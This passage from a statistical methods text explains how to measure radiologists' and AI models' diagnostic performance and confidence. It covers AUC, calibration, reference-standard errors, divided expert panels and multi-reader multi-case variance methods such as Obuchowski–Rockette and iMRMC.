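Allowing σ to vary can make a large difference to the estimated AUC. Chakraborty's example uses ratings of 110 cases from a clinical study. If σ is fixed at 1, a single operating point determines the whole curve. The most lenient point then implies an AUC of 0.82, while the strictest implies 0.92. Fitting both μ and σ to all the points gives a σ of 1.65 and an AUC of 0.87. A reader who answers only yes or no supplies a single point, which is a weak basis for estimating AUC.

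According to *Chapter 13 Binormal model*, most data sets have a σ above 1. One likely reason is that some lesions are obvious and others barely visible, so suspicion varies more among diseased cases than among healthy ones. The same pattern is likely in a study that mixes clear and ambiguous images. A σ above 1 also gives the fitted curve a "hook" near the top right corner, where it dips below the chance line as if experts did worse than guessing. In the 110-case example, this happens only at false-positive rates above 99.9%, so it hardly affects the area under the curve.

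The binormal model can fail badly when readers use only the ends of the scale. *Chapter 13 Degenerate ROC curves* gives the example of 100 healthy cases and 100 diseased ones, where 75 of the diseased cases are obvious and 25 look healthy. A sensible reader rates the 75 obvious cases 5 and everything else 1. This produces one operating point, with a true-positive rate of 0.75 and no false positives. Binormal curves with AUCs of 0.75, 0.90 and 1 all pass through that point, so the data fit all three equally well. Chakraborty prefers a straight line from the point to (1, 1), which assumes that the reader can only guess about the remaining cases. The area under this line is 0.875, the same as the empirical AUC.

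This happens with real readers too. In *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, Smith and Hillis (2025) analyse the study in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection on two kinds of MRI scan. For one radiologist and one kind of scan, the binormal fit gave an AUC of exactly 1 because there were no usable interior points. The empirical AUC was 0.9994, so the error was tiny, but in Chakraborty's example it could be 0.125. Language models often repeat two or three confidence values, so the empirical AUC is the safer choice for them.

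### Why AUC does not detect overconfidence

AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose a model sorted the 100 films into the same five levels and assigned each level a probability of an opacity. To be calibrated on these films, the probabilities would have to be 13%, 26%, 50%, 74% and 87%, the shares of films at each level that show an opacity. If they were 96%, 97%, 98%, 99% and 99.9% instead, the AUC would still be 0.825, even though every film would get a probability of at least 96% and half of the films have no opacity. A model that assigned 99.9% to every film with an opacity and 99% to every film without one would have a perfect AUC of 1.

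Any change to the ratings that keeps them in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged. Chakraborty simulated ratings for 1,900 cases and distorted the scale until the ratings bunched near the top, and the AUC was 0.99308 both before and after. This helps with radiologists, whose rating scales have no agreed probabilities. But it also means that a high AUC is no evidence that a model's 95% confidence can be taken literally. Calibration has to be checked separately.

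Merging ratings changes AUC. If the investigator reduces the five ratings to "yes" for 4 or 5 and "no" for the rest, the AUC in the example falls from 0.825 to 0.76, because many ordered pairs become ties. Rounding a model's probabilities can have the same effect.

Pooling ratings from readers who use the scale differently can also lower AUC. Suppose one reader rates every healthy film 1 and every diseased film 2, while another uses 3 and 4. Each has an AUC of 1, but a single curve drawn from all their ratings has an AUC of 0.75, because the first reader's diseased films rank below the second reader's healthy ones. Investigators should therefore draw a curve for each reader and average the AUCs, with a confidence interval that allows for differences between readers.

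### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Many AI papers, including Han and colleagues' ultrasound study, report a correctness AUC, the area under a curve that shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) explain how to draw the curve. For each confidence level, the investigator plots the share of right answers given with at least that confidence against the same share of wrong answers. Psychologists call this a type 2 ROC curve, while the ordinary curve for detecting a finding is called type 1.

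The two areas can be very different for the same ratings. If ratings of 4 and 5 in the table at the start count as "present", ratings of 1 and 2 count as "absent", and the 16 films rated 3 are left out, the reader is right on 68 of the other 84 films and wrong on 16. The reader is highly confident (a rating of 1 or 5) on 40 of the right answers (59%) and 6 of the wrong ones (38%). The correctness AUC is therefore about 0.61, while the AUC for detecting an opacity on the same 84 films is 0.84. Someone who compared a model's correctness AUC of 0.61 with a radiologist's detection AUC of 0.84 might wrongly conclude that the model was much worse.

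Correctness AUC also depends on how accurate the reader is. Fleming and Lau point out that a reader who answers at random can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is right only by chance. Suppose two readers follow the binormal model with σ = 1 and judge a set in which half the films show the finding. Both use all their evidence when stating confidence, so neither could state it any better given what it can see. If the first is right 69% of the time and the second 93%, their correctness AUCs will be 0.66 and 0.90.

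*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) found this pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model made two-way judgements about sentences, such as positive or negative, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Across three tasks, each with at least 10,000 sentences, correctness AUC closely followed how well the models did the task, with a rank correlation of 0.9.

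The usual correction starts from d′, the distance in standard deviations between the two distributions of suspicion. The investigator calculates meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal reader would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and divides it by the reader's actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the available evidence. The three models had ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90.

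The correction can reverse a comparison. Mistral had a higher ratio but a lower correctness AUC when telling spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek had when telling positive from negative ones. Servajean and Servajean found this reversal only by varying both the model and the task. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. Correctness AUC is therefore reasonable for comparing models of similar accuracy on the same cases, but risky for comparing clear films with divided ones, because accuracy is bound to differ between them.

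Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that the ratio is meaningless for open questions because they have no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. This would rule it out for a model that can name any diagnosis. Cacioli instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right.

Correctness AUC can also depend on very few errors. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, on written cases that pointed to either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. The model was right in 101 of 108 trials, so its correctness AUC of 0.876 depends on seven errors, all in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline. A model that made no errors would have no correctness AUC. Nazzal also excluded another 27 trials because their evidence was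 deliberately balanced, so neither diagnosis could count as right. An investigator studying ambiguous cases would lose the most ambiguous ones in the same way.

### When the location matters

On an ordinary ROC curve, a reader gets full credit for reporting an opacity even after looking at the wrong part of the lung. In the example, the reader gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 50 films with an opacity. Suppose that on 10 of those 34 films the reader was pointing at a normal shadow and had missed the real opacity. The true-positive rate would fall from 68% to 48% if the location had to be correct.

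Free-response ROC (FROC) analysis accounts for location. The reader marks every suspicious spot and rates each one. A mark close enough to a real lesion counts as a hit, and any other mark is a false positive. The FROC curve plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false positives per image as the rating threshold changes. Because a reader can make any number of false positives, the horizontal axis has no fixed end and the area under the curve has no fixed maximum.

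A common alternative, the AFROC curve, uses the share of healthy images with at least one false mark instead of the average number of false marks. The area under it is the chance that a lesion gets a higher rating than the most suspicious spot on a healthy image. In a simpler design, location ROC, the reader marks only the most suspicious spot on each image. The free software package *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Observer Performance* covers both free-response and location ROC data.

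Location matters when the next step depends on it, as with a biopsy, or when a patient may have several lesions. It matters less if any suspicious film leads to the same CT scan, and hardly at all for an enlarged heart. Recording location is also useful when testing AI confidence. A model that is 95% confident because of a rib shadow may be right about the film by luck, and its confidence may be unreliable on films from another hospital. The investigator can ask the model to mark or name each suspicious region and give a confidence for it.

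The panel then also has to mark locations, and the investigator has to decide in advance how close a mark must be to count as correct. If three of five radiologists report an opacity but each marks a different place, the film has a majority for the finding but not for any location.

### Errors in the reference standard

Random label errors pull AUC towards 0.5. In the notation of *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), π is the share of cases with a positive label that truly have the finding, and π′ is the share of cases with a negative label that do. Suppose the investigator draws one case from each group. With probability π(1 − π′) the labels are the right way round, and with probability (1 − π)π′ they are reversed. Otherwise both cases are of the same kind, and which one gets the higher rating is a matter of chance. If the errors are unrelated to the reader's ratings,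 it follows that

measured AUC = 0.5 + (π − π′) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the reader's AUC of 0.825 becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.325, or 0.76.

Even a good panel's errors can substantially lower a model's measured AUC. The majority vote of the three independent readers described earlier had a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 97%. If 20% of patients have the disease, a perfect model will have a measured AUC of about 0.93 against that panel's labels. If only 2% have it, most of the panel's positive labels will be wrong, and the perfect model's measured AUC will be about 0.70. Label errors make measured AUC depend on prevalence, even though true AUC does not.

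Random errors shrink the gap between AUC and 0.5 by the same proportion for every model, so with enough cases they don't change the ranking of the models. But errors on ambiguous images aren't spread evenly. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers labels that are more likely to be wrong near the boundary between the two classes. Such errors can do less harm. If the panel mislabeled five films with an opacity and five without, and the reader had rated all ten 3, the table and the AUC of 0.825 would stay the same.

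If the panel makes the same errors as the model, the model's measured AUC can rise. Suppose a model produced the ratings in the table, and the panel missed the three opacities that the model rated 1 and reported an opacity on each of the three clear films that the model rated 5. The measured AUC would be 0.92, compared with about 0.79 if the panel had made the same number of errors at random. A high AUC against a panel may therefore partly reflect mistakes that the model learned from similar radiologists.

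In Cacioli's work, label errors favoured one model. Software that marked answers to trivia questions often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models wrote longer answers than others. After Cacioli corrected the labels, the accuracy of one Mistral model rose from 43% to 56%, but its correctness AUC fell from 0.855 to 0.792. The other three models' AUCs rose slightly, and Mistral dropped from first place to third. Mistral presumably had low confidence in the wrongly rejected answers, so the software's mistakes made that confidence look well judged. Software that compares a model's free-text diagnoses with a panel's could make the same kind of error.

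### When the panel is divided

When a panel disagrees on a case, an investigator can drop the case, score it against the majority label, or weight it by the panel's vote share. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* recommends weighting. If p is the share of votes for the finding, each case counts as p of a positive case and 1 − p of a negative one. The probability-weighted AUC compares all pairs of cases as before, but gives each pair the weight p₁(1 − p₂), where the first case is treated as positive and the second as negative. One of the paper's two versions of the formula also pairs each case with itself, which makes almost no difference with hundreds of cases.

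A hypothetical set of 100 films shows how the choice affects a comparison. All five panel members report an opacity on 40 films, and all five report none on another 40. They split three to two on the remaining 20, with the majority reporting an opacity on 10 and none on the other 10. A cautious model gives the unanimous positives its highest rating, the unanimous negatives its lowest, and all 20 divided films the same rating in between. A decisive model always follows the majority, giving the same high rating to the 50 films where most of the panel reports an opacity and the same low rating to the other 50.

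| Treatment of divided films | AUC of the cautious model | AUC of the decisive model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use the majority label | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weight by vote share | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Dropping the divided films makes the models look identical and removes the cases that the study is about. The other two methods rank the models differently, and the right choice between them depends on what the confidence should predict. If it should predict a future reader's answer, weighting correctly penalises the decisive model for treating a three-to-two film like a unanimous one. If it should predict whether disease is present, and CT scans later showed that the majority was right every time, the decisive model's perfect score would be correct. When nobody can verify whether disease is present, the weights should be probabilities of disease estimated from the votes, for example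 by Dawid and Skene's method, instead of the vote shares.

Real rankings change too, though often by small amounts. The same paper rescored ten leading CheXpert models on cardiomegaly. The model with the highest ordinary AUC (0.947) ranked sixth on weighted AUC (0.832), and the model ranked fourth (0.943) moved to first (0.836). These gaps are probably too small to mean much with 500 films. The researchers also redrew the votes at random 1,000 times and report that weighting made rankings more stable, but for AUC the improvement was statistically significant on only three of nine tasks.

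Weighted AUCs are lower because even the best possible model can't predict which way an individual reader will go on a divided film. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give a formula for the highest AUC that any model could reach:

best AUC = 1 − E[min(p₁(1 − p₂), p₂(1 − p₁))] / (2θ(1 − θ)),

where E is the average over random pairs of cases and θ is the average of p. For the 100 films above, the best AUC is 0.984. If every film in a set split three to two, half of them in each direction, it would be only 0.60. A model that scored 0.58 on such films would be close to the limit, although by the usual standards of radiology that looks like failure.

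The limit is accurate only if the vote shares are. Suppose exactly half of all radiologists would report an opacity on every film. No model could then achieve an area under the curve above 0.5. But a panel of five would by chance divide differently on different films, and putting its vote shares into the formula would give a limit of about 0.75. An investigator with only five votes per film would therefore overestimate how well a model could do.

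## Separating the effects of readers, cases and model runs

When five radiologists each read the same 50 films with an opacity, they produce 250 readings. Because readings of the same film are correlated, the 250 readings contain less information than readings of 250 different films would. Each radiologist's readings are also correlated, since someone who reports every faint shadow will do so on all 50 films. An investigator who pools the readings as if they were independent will get a margin of error that is too small.

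Suppose five radiologists each read the same 50 films with opacities and find 80% of the opacities, and the correlation between two radiologists' results on the same film is 0.4. Pooling the 250 readings as if they were independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250), or 2.5 percentage points. But the correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the standard error is 4.1 points and the 250 readings are equivalent to about 96 independent ones. If an investigator used the pooled standard error to test at the 5% level whether sensitivity differs from a benchmark, the false positive rate would be about 22%. Differences in skill among the radiologists would raise that rate further.

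Statisticians often analyse related observations with a mixed model, which explains each observation by the effects of the reader and the case. This doesn't work for AUC, which is calculated from a reader's ratings of a set of cases. As the statistician Stephen Hillis explains in a talk abstract from the University of Iowa, a measure of reader performance has no value for an individual case.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

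In 1995 Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette proposed modelling each reader's AUC directly and allowing the errors to be correlated. With later corrections by Hillis, this is now the standard method. For a study in which every reader reads every case with each technique, the model is

θ_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij.

- θ_ij is the AUC of reader j with technique i.
- μ is the average AUC over all readers and techniques.
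- τ_i is the effect of technique i, which is usually what the study is meant to measure. It is a fixed number because the investigator chose these particular techniques.
- R_j is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader, whatever the technique.
- (τR)_ij is how much reader j in particular gains or loses with technique i, for example because of experience with it.
- ε_ij is the error that comes from having this sample of cases rather than another, together with the reader's own inconsistency.

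The two reader terms are random draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero, because other readers could have taken part. The errors also average zero, but they are not independent. A sample with many easy cases raises everybody's AUC at once. Covariance measures how strongly two errors move together, and the model has three of them:

| Term | Whose errors it links |
|---|---|
| Cov1 | One reader with two techniques |
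| Cov2 | Two readers with the same technique |
| Cov3 | Two readers with different techniques |

A fourth quantity, Var, is the variance of a single error. *Chapter 19 Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, from Chakraborty's online textbook, explains that Cov1 should normally be larger than Cov2, because readers agree more with themselves than with one another. Cov3 should be the smallest.

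To measure these quantities directly, the investigator would have to repeat the study with many new samples of patients. The jackknife estimates them from one sample. The investigator removes one case, recalculates every AUC, puts the case back and repeats this for each of the other cases. If removing a case changes two readers' AUCs in the same direction, that case adds to the covariance between them. The bootstrap draws new sets of cases at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and needs many draws. For one radiologist in the aortic dissection study, Chakraborty's bootstrap estimate of Cov1 was 0.00028 with 200 draws and 0.00037 with 20,000. The second estimate matches the jackknife's.

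That radiologist's Var was 0.00070. The standard error of the difference between the two kinds of scan is √(2(Var − Cov1)), or 0.026. If the radiologist had read a different group of patients with each kind of scan, Cov1 would have been zero and the standard error 0.037. Correlation therefore makes a comparison on the same cases more precise, but it makes an average over several readers less precise than it would appear from pooling.

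With J readers and two techniques, the standard error of the difference in average AUC is

√( (2/J) × [MS(TR) + J × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)] ).

The mean square MS(TR) measures how much the difference between techniques varies from reader to reader. Dividing by J, the number of readers, reduces its contribution as readers are added. The covariances are multiplied by J, which cancels that division, so adding readers doesn't change their contribution and only adding cases can reduce it.

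A confidence interval also depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well the data determine the standard error. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used J − 1 for two techniques, so a study with five readers had only four. In *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Chakraborty recalls simulating 2,000 studies of techniques that did not differ. A valid test at the 5% level should wrongly report a difference in about 100 of them, but the original test never did, so it would also have missed many real differences. Chakraborty told Hillis, who suggested a different formula:

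df = (J − 1) × [MS(TR) + J × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]² / MS(TR)².

With this change, the simulated studies found a difference 5% of the time. The original formula treated the whole standard error as if it came from a few readers, when part of it comes from a much larger number of cases. Hillis's formula gives more degrees of freedom when the cases contribute more of the uncertainty.

### Two alternatives

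The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, published in 1992, gives each case a score so that researchers can use an ordinary analysis of variance. The score, called a pseudovalue, is K times the AUC with all K cases, minus (K − 1) times the AUC without that case. If a reader's AUC is 0.825 on 100 films and 0.827 without one of them, that film's pseudovalue is 100 × 0.825 − 99 × 0.827, or about 0.63. This is below 0.825 because including the film lowers the reader's AUC.

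Critics object that the method treats pseudovalues as independent when they are not, but in practice this often makes no difference. According to Hillis and Schartz, the two methods are equivalent for a fully crossed study if both estimate AUC the same way and the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis uses the jackknife. The Obuchowski–Rockette method has the firmer statistical basis, and statisticians have extended it to other designs, including split-plot studies.

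The FDA's iMRMC software uses a third approach, based on what statisticians call U-statistics. Gallas gives the variance of the average AUC as a sum of seven parts:

σ₀²/N₀ + σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀₁²/(N₀N₁) + σ_R²/N_R + σ₀R²/(N₀N_R) + σ₁R²/(N₁N_R) + σ₀₁R²/(N₀N₁N_R).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of cases without and with disease, and N_R is the number of readers. The first three parts come from the cases, the fourth from the readers, and the last three from readers finding different cases hard. This approach needs no model of how readers' AUCs vary, and the formula shows what extra data would achieve. For example, adding cases without disease does not reduce σ₁²/N₁, so a study with 20 cancer cases can remain imprecise even if it has thousands of cases without disease.

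For two techniques and the empirical AUC, iMRMC's test statistic is the same as the Obuchowski–Rockette one without the rule that replaces a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero, though the degrees of freedom differ. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, shows that leaving out the rule can produce an impossible negative variance estimate when the techniques are nearly identical. In simulations of identical techniques, this happened in about 10% of studies with three readers and 50 cases and 0.3% of those with ten readers and 100 cases. An investigator who compares radiologists helped by two very similar versions of an AI model should therefore keep the rule.

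Free software is available for all of these methods. The R package MRMCaov carries out the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis, and iMRMC is available as a Java application and an R package. Chakraborty's R package RJafroc also has a function for comparing one algorithm with a group of radiologists.

### One model against five readers

An AI model that reads the films by itself is neither a second technique nor an ordinary member of the group of readers. *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, also by Chakraborty, describes a simple way to compare radiologists with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on an image. The investigator subtracts the software's AUC from each radiologist's and tests whether the average difference is zero.

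Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.86 and five radiologists, reading the same films, have AUCs of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.89. Taking the model's AUC minus each radiologist's, the differences are 0.08, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.03, with a mean of 0.03. Their variance, MS(R), is 0.00185. Suppose also that the jackknife gives a covariance of 0.0006 between the errors in any two of these differences. The standard error is then

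√( (MS(R) + J × Cov2) / J ) = √( (0.00185 + 5 × 0.0006) / 5 ) = 0.031.

Hillis's formula gives

df = (J − 1) × (MS(R) + J × Cov2)² / MS(R)² = 4 × 0.00485² / 0.00185²,

or about 27. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends 2.05 standard errors either side of 0.03, from −0.034 to 0.094. The model could be slightly worse than the average radiologist or a good deal better.

The covariance matters because all five differences use the same model AUC. If the sample happens to suit the model, all five will be too high. The covariance between two differences equals the covariance between two readers, plus the variance of the model's AUC, minus twice the covariance between a reader and the model. Values of 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.0002 would give the 0.0006 in this example.

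Chakraborty's results on real data confirm both formulas. Nine radiologists and a CAD program read 200 mammograms, 80 of them with a malignant mass. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the radiologists correctly located 71% of the masses on average and the program 59%. MS(R) was 0.00281 and the covariance between differences was 0.00307. These values give a standard error of 0.058 and 937 degrees of freedom, the same as the software's output. The program's own variance was 0.00337, while the covariance between two radiologists was 0.00122. Most of the uncertainty thus came from how well this sample of cases suited the program, and recruiting more radiologists would not have reduced it.

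Ignoring one source of variation narrows the interval. The calculation for the last row of the table uses an assumed error variance of 0.0010 for each difference.

| What could have been different | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | 0.031 | −0.034 to 0.094 |
| Readers only | 0.019 | −0.023 to 0.083 |
| Cases only | 0.026 | −0.021 to 0.081 |

The "readers only" interval applies to other radiologists reading exactly these films. It could be the right interval if the films were a fixed examination that every radiologist had to take, but a hospital wants to know about future patients. The "cases only" interval applies to new patients, but only if the same five radiologists read their films.

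Ignoring differences between cases can change a study's conclusion. On the 200 mammograms, the radiologists' average AUC was 0.849 and the program's was 0.817. An analysis that allowed only for differences between radiologists gave an interval for this gap of 0.009 to 0.055 and a p-value of 0.012. When Chakraborty also allowed for differences between cases, the interval was −0.031 to 0.094 and the p-value was 0.32.

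One earlier study lacked a suitable method, so it copied the software's ratings once for each radiologist and entered the copies as if they came from a second technique. Chakraborty found that this gives the correct p-value but wrongly estimates that the radiologists do not differ in skill. An investigator who used those estimates to plan another study could get the wrong sample size.

The radiologists' observed AUCs also make them look more different than they are, because each AUC includes some error from the sample of cases. In *Estimating latent reader-performance variability using the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, Hillis, Al Mohammad and Brennan (2019) estimated a 95% range of 0.18 for readers' observed AUCs and warned that such ranges can greatly overstate differences in true ability. So in the five-reader example, the AUCs alone don't show that the model beats four of the five radiologists.

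### Noninferiority

The difference of 0.03 in the five-reader example is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the model and the radiologists are equivalent. A small enough study will rarely find a significant difference, even between a good model and a poor one. The interval is more informative because it shows which differences are compatible with the data.

An investigator who wants to show that a model is good enough can use a noninferiority test. This requires a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss of performance. The model is noninferior if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. In the example, the lower end of the interval is −0.034, so the model passes with a margin of 0.05 but fails with a margin of 0.03. The investigator therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the results, and should justify it by what such a loss would mean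 for patients.

Equivalence is harder to show than noninferiority because the interval must lie within the margin on both sides. The example does not show equivalence at a margin of 0.05, since the model could be better by as much as 0.094. Few hospitals would object to a better model, so noninferiority is usually the more useful claim. Equivalence is more relevant when testing, for example, whether a new prompt leaves a model's performance unchanged.

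Noninferiority studies can need many readers and cases. In Hillis and Schartz's example, if the new technique is really 0.02 better than the old one, showing noninferiority with a margin of 0.03 takes as many readers and cases as detecting a difference of 0.05. If the two were equally good, the study would have to be considerably larger. Comparing each version of a model only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. Five updates could each lose 0.02 and pass with a margin of 0.03, but together they would lose 0.10. Comparing every version with the same radiologists or the original model avoids this.

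Because AUC does not detect overconfidence, a claim about confidence needs its own measure and margin. Chakraborty's method, which subtracts the model's result from each reader's, works for any measure that gives each reader a single number. An investigator could use it for correctness AUC if the radiologists and the model rated their confidence in the same way.

### Variation between runs of a model

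A model's internal values, or weights, are fixed once training ends, so the investigator should treat it as one particular reader, and the result applies only to that version. The model's AUC still has a margin of error, because a different sample of cases would have given a different AUC. For this reason, Chakraborty warns against treating a program's AUC as a known constant.

Many language models choose each word partly at random, so a model with fixed weights can still give different diagnoses for the same film and prompt. Chakraborty argues that CAD programs vary so little from run to run, compared with the differences between radiologists, that an analysis can ignore this variation. That was reasonable for CAD programs, but an investigator should check whether it holds for a language model.

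Suppose a model is always right on 80 of 100 films and right half the time on each of the other 20. Its expected accuracy is 90%, but one run might score 87% and the next 92%, because the standard deviation between runs is 2.2 points. In any two runs, the model will get roughly 10 films right once and wrong once. The overall score therefore varies much less between runs than the answers for individual patients do.

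*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) reports a similar contrast. The researchers gave 106 multiple-choice questions with brain and spine images to neuroradiologists, residents and four models, and ran the models repeatedly. The neuroradiologists averaged 91.5%, while GPT-5 scored 23.6 points lower and Gemini 2.5 21.7 points lower. Both models did better than earlier ones from the same companies, but more accurate models were not always more consistent. The researchers warn that a stable average does not make individual answers reliable.

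Repeated runs reduce the standard error, but only to a limit set by the number of films. In the example, a single run on 100 films has a standard error of 3.0 points. Ten runs reduce it to about 2.1, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 2.0. Pooling the 1,000 answers from ten runs as if each were a new observation gives 0.95, which is too low because there are still only 100 films. Ten runs are therefore worthwhile, but getting the standard error below 2.0 points requires more films.

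The investigator should keep all the runs of a case together. If the claim is about a single run, the investigator calculates the AUC for each run and averages the results. If the claim is about a combined answer, the investigator combines the ratings for each case, then calculates one AUC. In both analyses, the jackknife should remove all ten runs of a case at once, so that it allows for random variation in the answers without further correction.

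The jackknife does not account for changes that affect every film in a run. If a company updates its model halfway through the study, or the investigator changes the prompt, all the later answers may shift together. Recording the model version and running the prompts in a mixed order can help detect such shifts. An investigator who wants the result to apply to other prompts has to test several and report how much the results differ.

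### Why several models are not a panel

An investigator who is short of radiologists cannot make up the number by testing five AI models and treating them as five readers. There is no obvious population of models from which five commercial products would be a random sample, so the result would not extend to other models. *Chapter 19 Introduction to the Obuchowski-Rockette method* gives the comparison of two AI algorithms as an example where readers should be treated as fixed. The investigator can then use the formula for one radiologist with two techniques, putting the two algorithms in place of the techniques.

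Models can also share errors because they learned from the same public images, the same radiologists' reports or even the same parent model. The five neural networks in Cino and colleagues' skin study shared far more errors than chance would produce. Suppose the errors of five models have an average correlation of 0.6. The formula used for the radiologists' pooled readings then gives the equivalent of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent models. Confidence from all five about the same film is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent readers.

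Investigators should report each model's results separately and measure how often pairs of models make the same mistake. An average over several models fairly describes those models, but investigators should not assume that its margin of error applies to the next model released.

### Agreement with a future pathologist

The methods so far account for the limited number of readers and cases, but not for mistaken assumptions about how the readings are related. Olayinka's October 2026 analysis of the NuCLS breast-cancer data suggests that such mistakes can matter more than the limited numbers. It estimates how often HoVer-Net, a program that detects cell nuclei, would agree with a new pathologist about whether a nucleus is present at each of 1,144 locations.

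The five pathologists' average agreement with the AI was about 55% both with and without suggestions from another algorithm. However, 19.62% of the paired readings switched between agreement and disagreement. The average barely moved because 515 pairs changed in one direction and 503 in the other.

The pathologists also agreed with HoVer-Net much more often when it reported a nucleus (about 86% of the time) than when it reported none (about 20%). The overall agreement of 55% is hardly better than chance. The pathologists reported a nucleus in 83% of all their readings and HoVer-Net at 52% of the locations, so a program that marked 52% of locations at random would have agreed with them about 51% of the time.

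The estimated difference between the two conditions was close to zero in every analysis. The iMRMC method gave a 95% interval of −2.3 to 2.4 percentage points. A statistical model of the pathologists' answers gave −0.3 to 0.1, and a model that also assumed some nuclei are easier for both people and software gave −1.4 to 1.3. Olayinka does not conclude that the conditions are equivalent, because the study had no equivalence margin. Even if the study had set a margin of 3 points in advance, the conclusion would have depended on the assumptions used. The iMRMC interval lies within that margin, but under some of the other assumptions Olayinka tested, the intervals reached about 5 points in either direction.

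The level of agreement depended much more on the assumptions. The model based only on the pathologists' answers estimated agreement with a future pathologist at about 53%, and the model with shared difficulty estimated it at 58%. Olayinka then varied how strongly a pathologist's answer was related to HoVer-Net's beyond what the first model implied, and the estimate ranged from 41% to 64%. Different assumptions about missing readings changed it by only about one percentage point.

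The 1,144 locations came from only five patients, and nuclei on the same slide share the same tumour, staining and image quality. For a claim about new patients, the sample size is therefore much closer to five than to 1,144. Leaving out one patient at a time gave estimates from 50% to 65%.

The difference between two conditions is more stable than the level in either one because many errors cancel. If a wrong assumption raises both estimates by 5 points, the difference stays the same. Olayinka checked this with 800 artificial data sets, each breaking the assumptions in one of eight ways. The difference was generally easier to recover than the levels. The clear exception was when the relationship between the pathologists' answers and the AI's changed from one condition to the other. Both statistical models then got the difference wrong by more than 2 points, and none of their 95% intervals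 contained the true value.

Many studies of AI assistance show readers the answers of the same model they are testing. Readers who follow those answers will agree with the model more often than they would if they worked alone. NuCLS did not have this problem with HoVer-Net, which was not the source of its suggestions. However, the NuCLS pathologists always worked without suggestions first, so practice could also have changed their answers. A study meant to measure the effect of suggestions should randomly assign which images each pathologist sees with them.

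## Scoring confidence against a divided panel

If 60% of radiologists would report an opacity on a film, a radiologist chosen at random has a 60% chance of agreeing with them. Even an excellent reader will therefore score badly against the majority answer on films that divide experts. Elangovan and colleagues model this as tossing a biased coin whose probability of landing on the majority answer equals that answer's vote share. On 100 films with a vote share of 60%, a reader has a 98% chance of matching the majority at least 50 times but only about a 0.002% chance of matching it at least 80 times. With a vote share of 90%, the chance of at least 80 matches is 99%.

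The researchers tested the coin-toss model on the 500 CheXpert films. Three radiologists from outside the panel and four AI models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini) judged nine findings, and the researchers compared their answers with the majority vote of the five panel radiologists. The outside radiologists' average accuracy was 95% where the panel was unanimous and 63% where it split three to two. The coin-toss model predicts nearly 100% and 60%. The table gives the accuracies for two of the findings, where "support devices" means objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

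| Finding and panel vote | Films | Outside radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity, 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Lung opacity, 4–1 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| Lung opacity, 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Support devices, 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Support devices, 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

Elangovan and colleagues found that the average gap in F1 score between radiologists and models nearly vanished on films where the panel split three to two. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right, so a model can score well by often answering "present". On the three-to-two films for support devices, a model that reported a device every time would have an F1 of 0.73, compared with the radiologists' 0.72. The gap in accuracy also narrowed, but by less. Averaged over the nine findings,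 Gemini 3 was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the radiologists on three-to-two films and 10 points less on unanimous ones.

Films that split the panel are also poor for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 looked at least as good as Gemini 3 on the three-to-two films, although it was clearly worse on the unanimous ones. Random guessing matches the majority half the time, and a radiologist scores only 13 points higher than that on three-to-two films, compared with 45 points higher on unanimous films.

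### Whether the limit applies to models

The coin-toss model treats the vote share of five radiologists as the share among all radiologists. This works well on average but badly for some findings. Under the model, the outside radiologists should have matched the majority 80% of the time on four-to-one films. They matched it 73% of the time for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 93% of the time for pneumonia. The majority reported pneumonia on only one of the 82 four-to-one films, so most of the others were probably fairly clear films on which one panel member mistakenly reported it.

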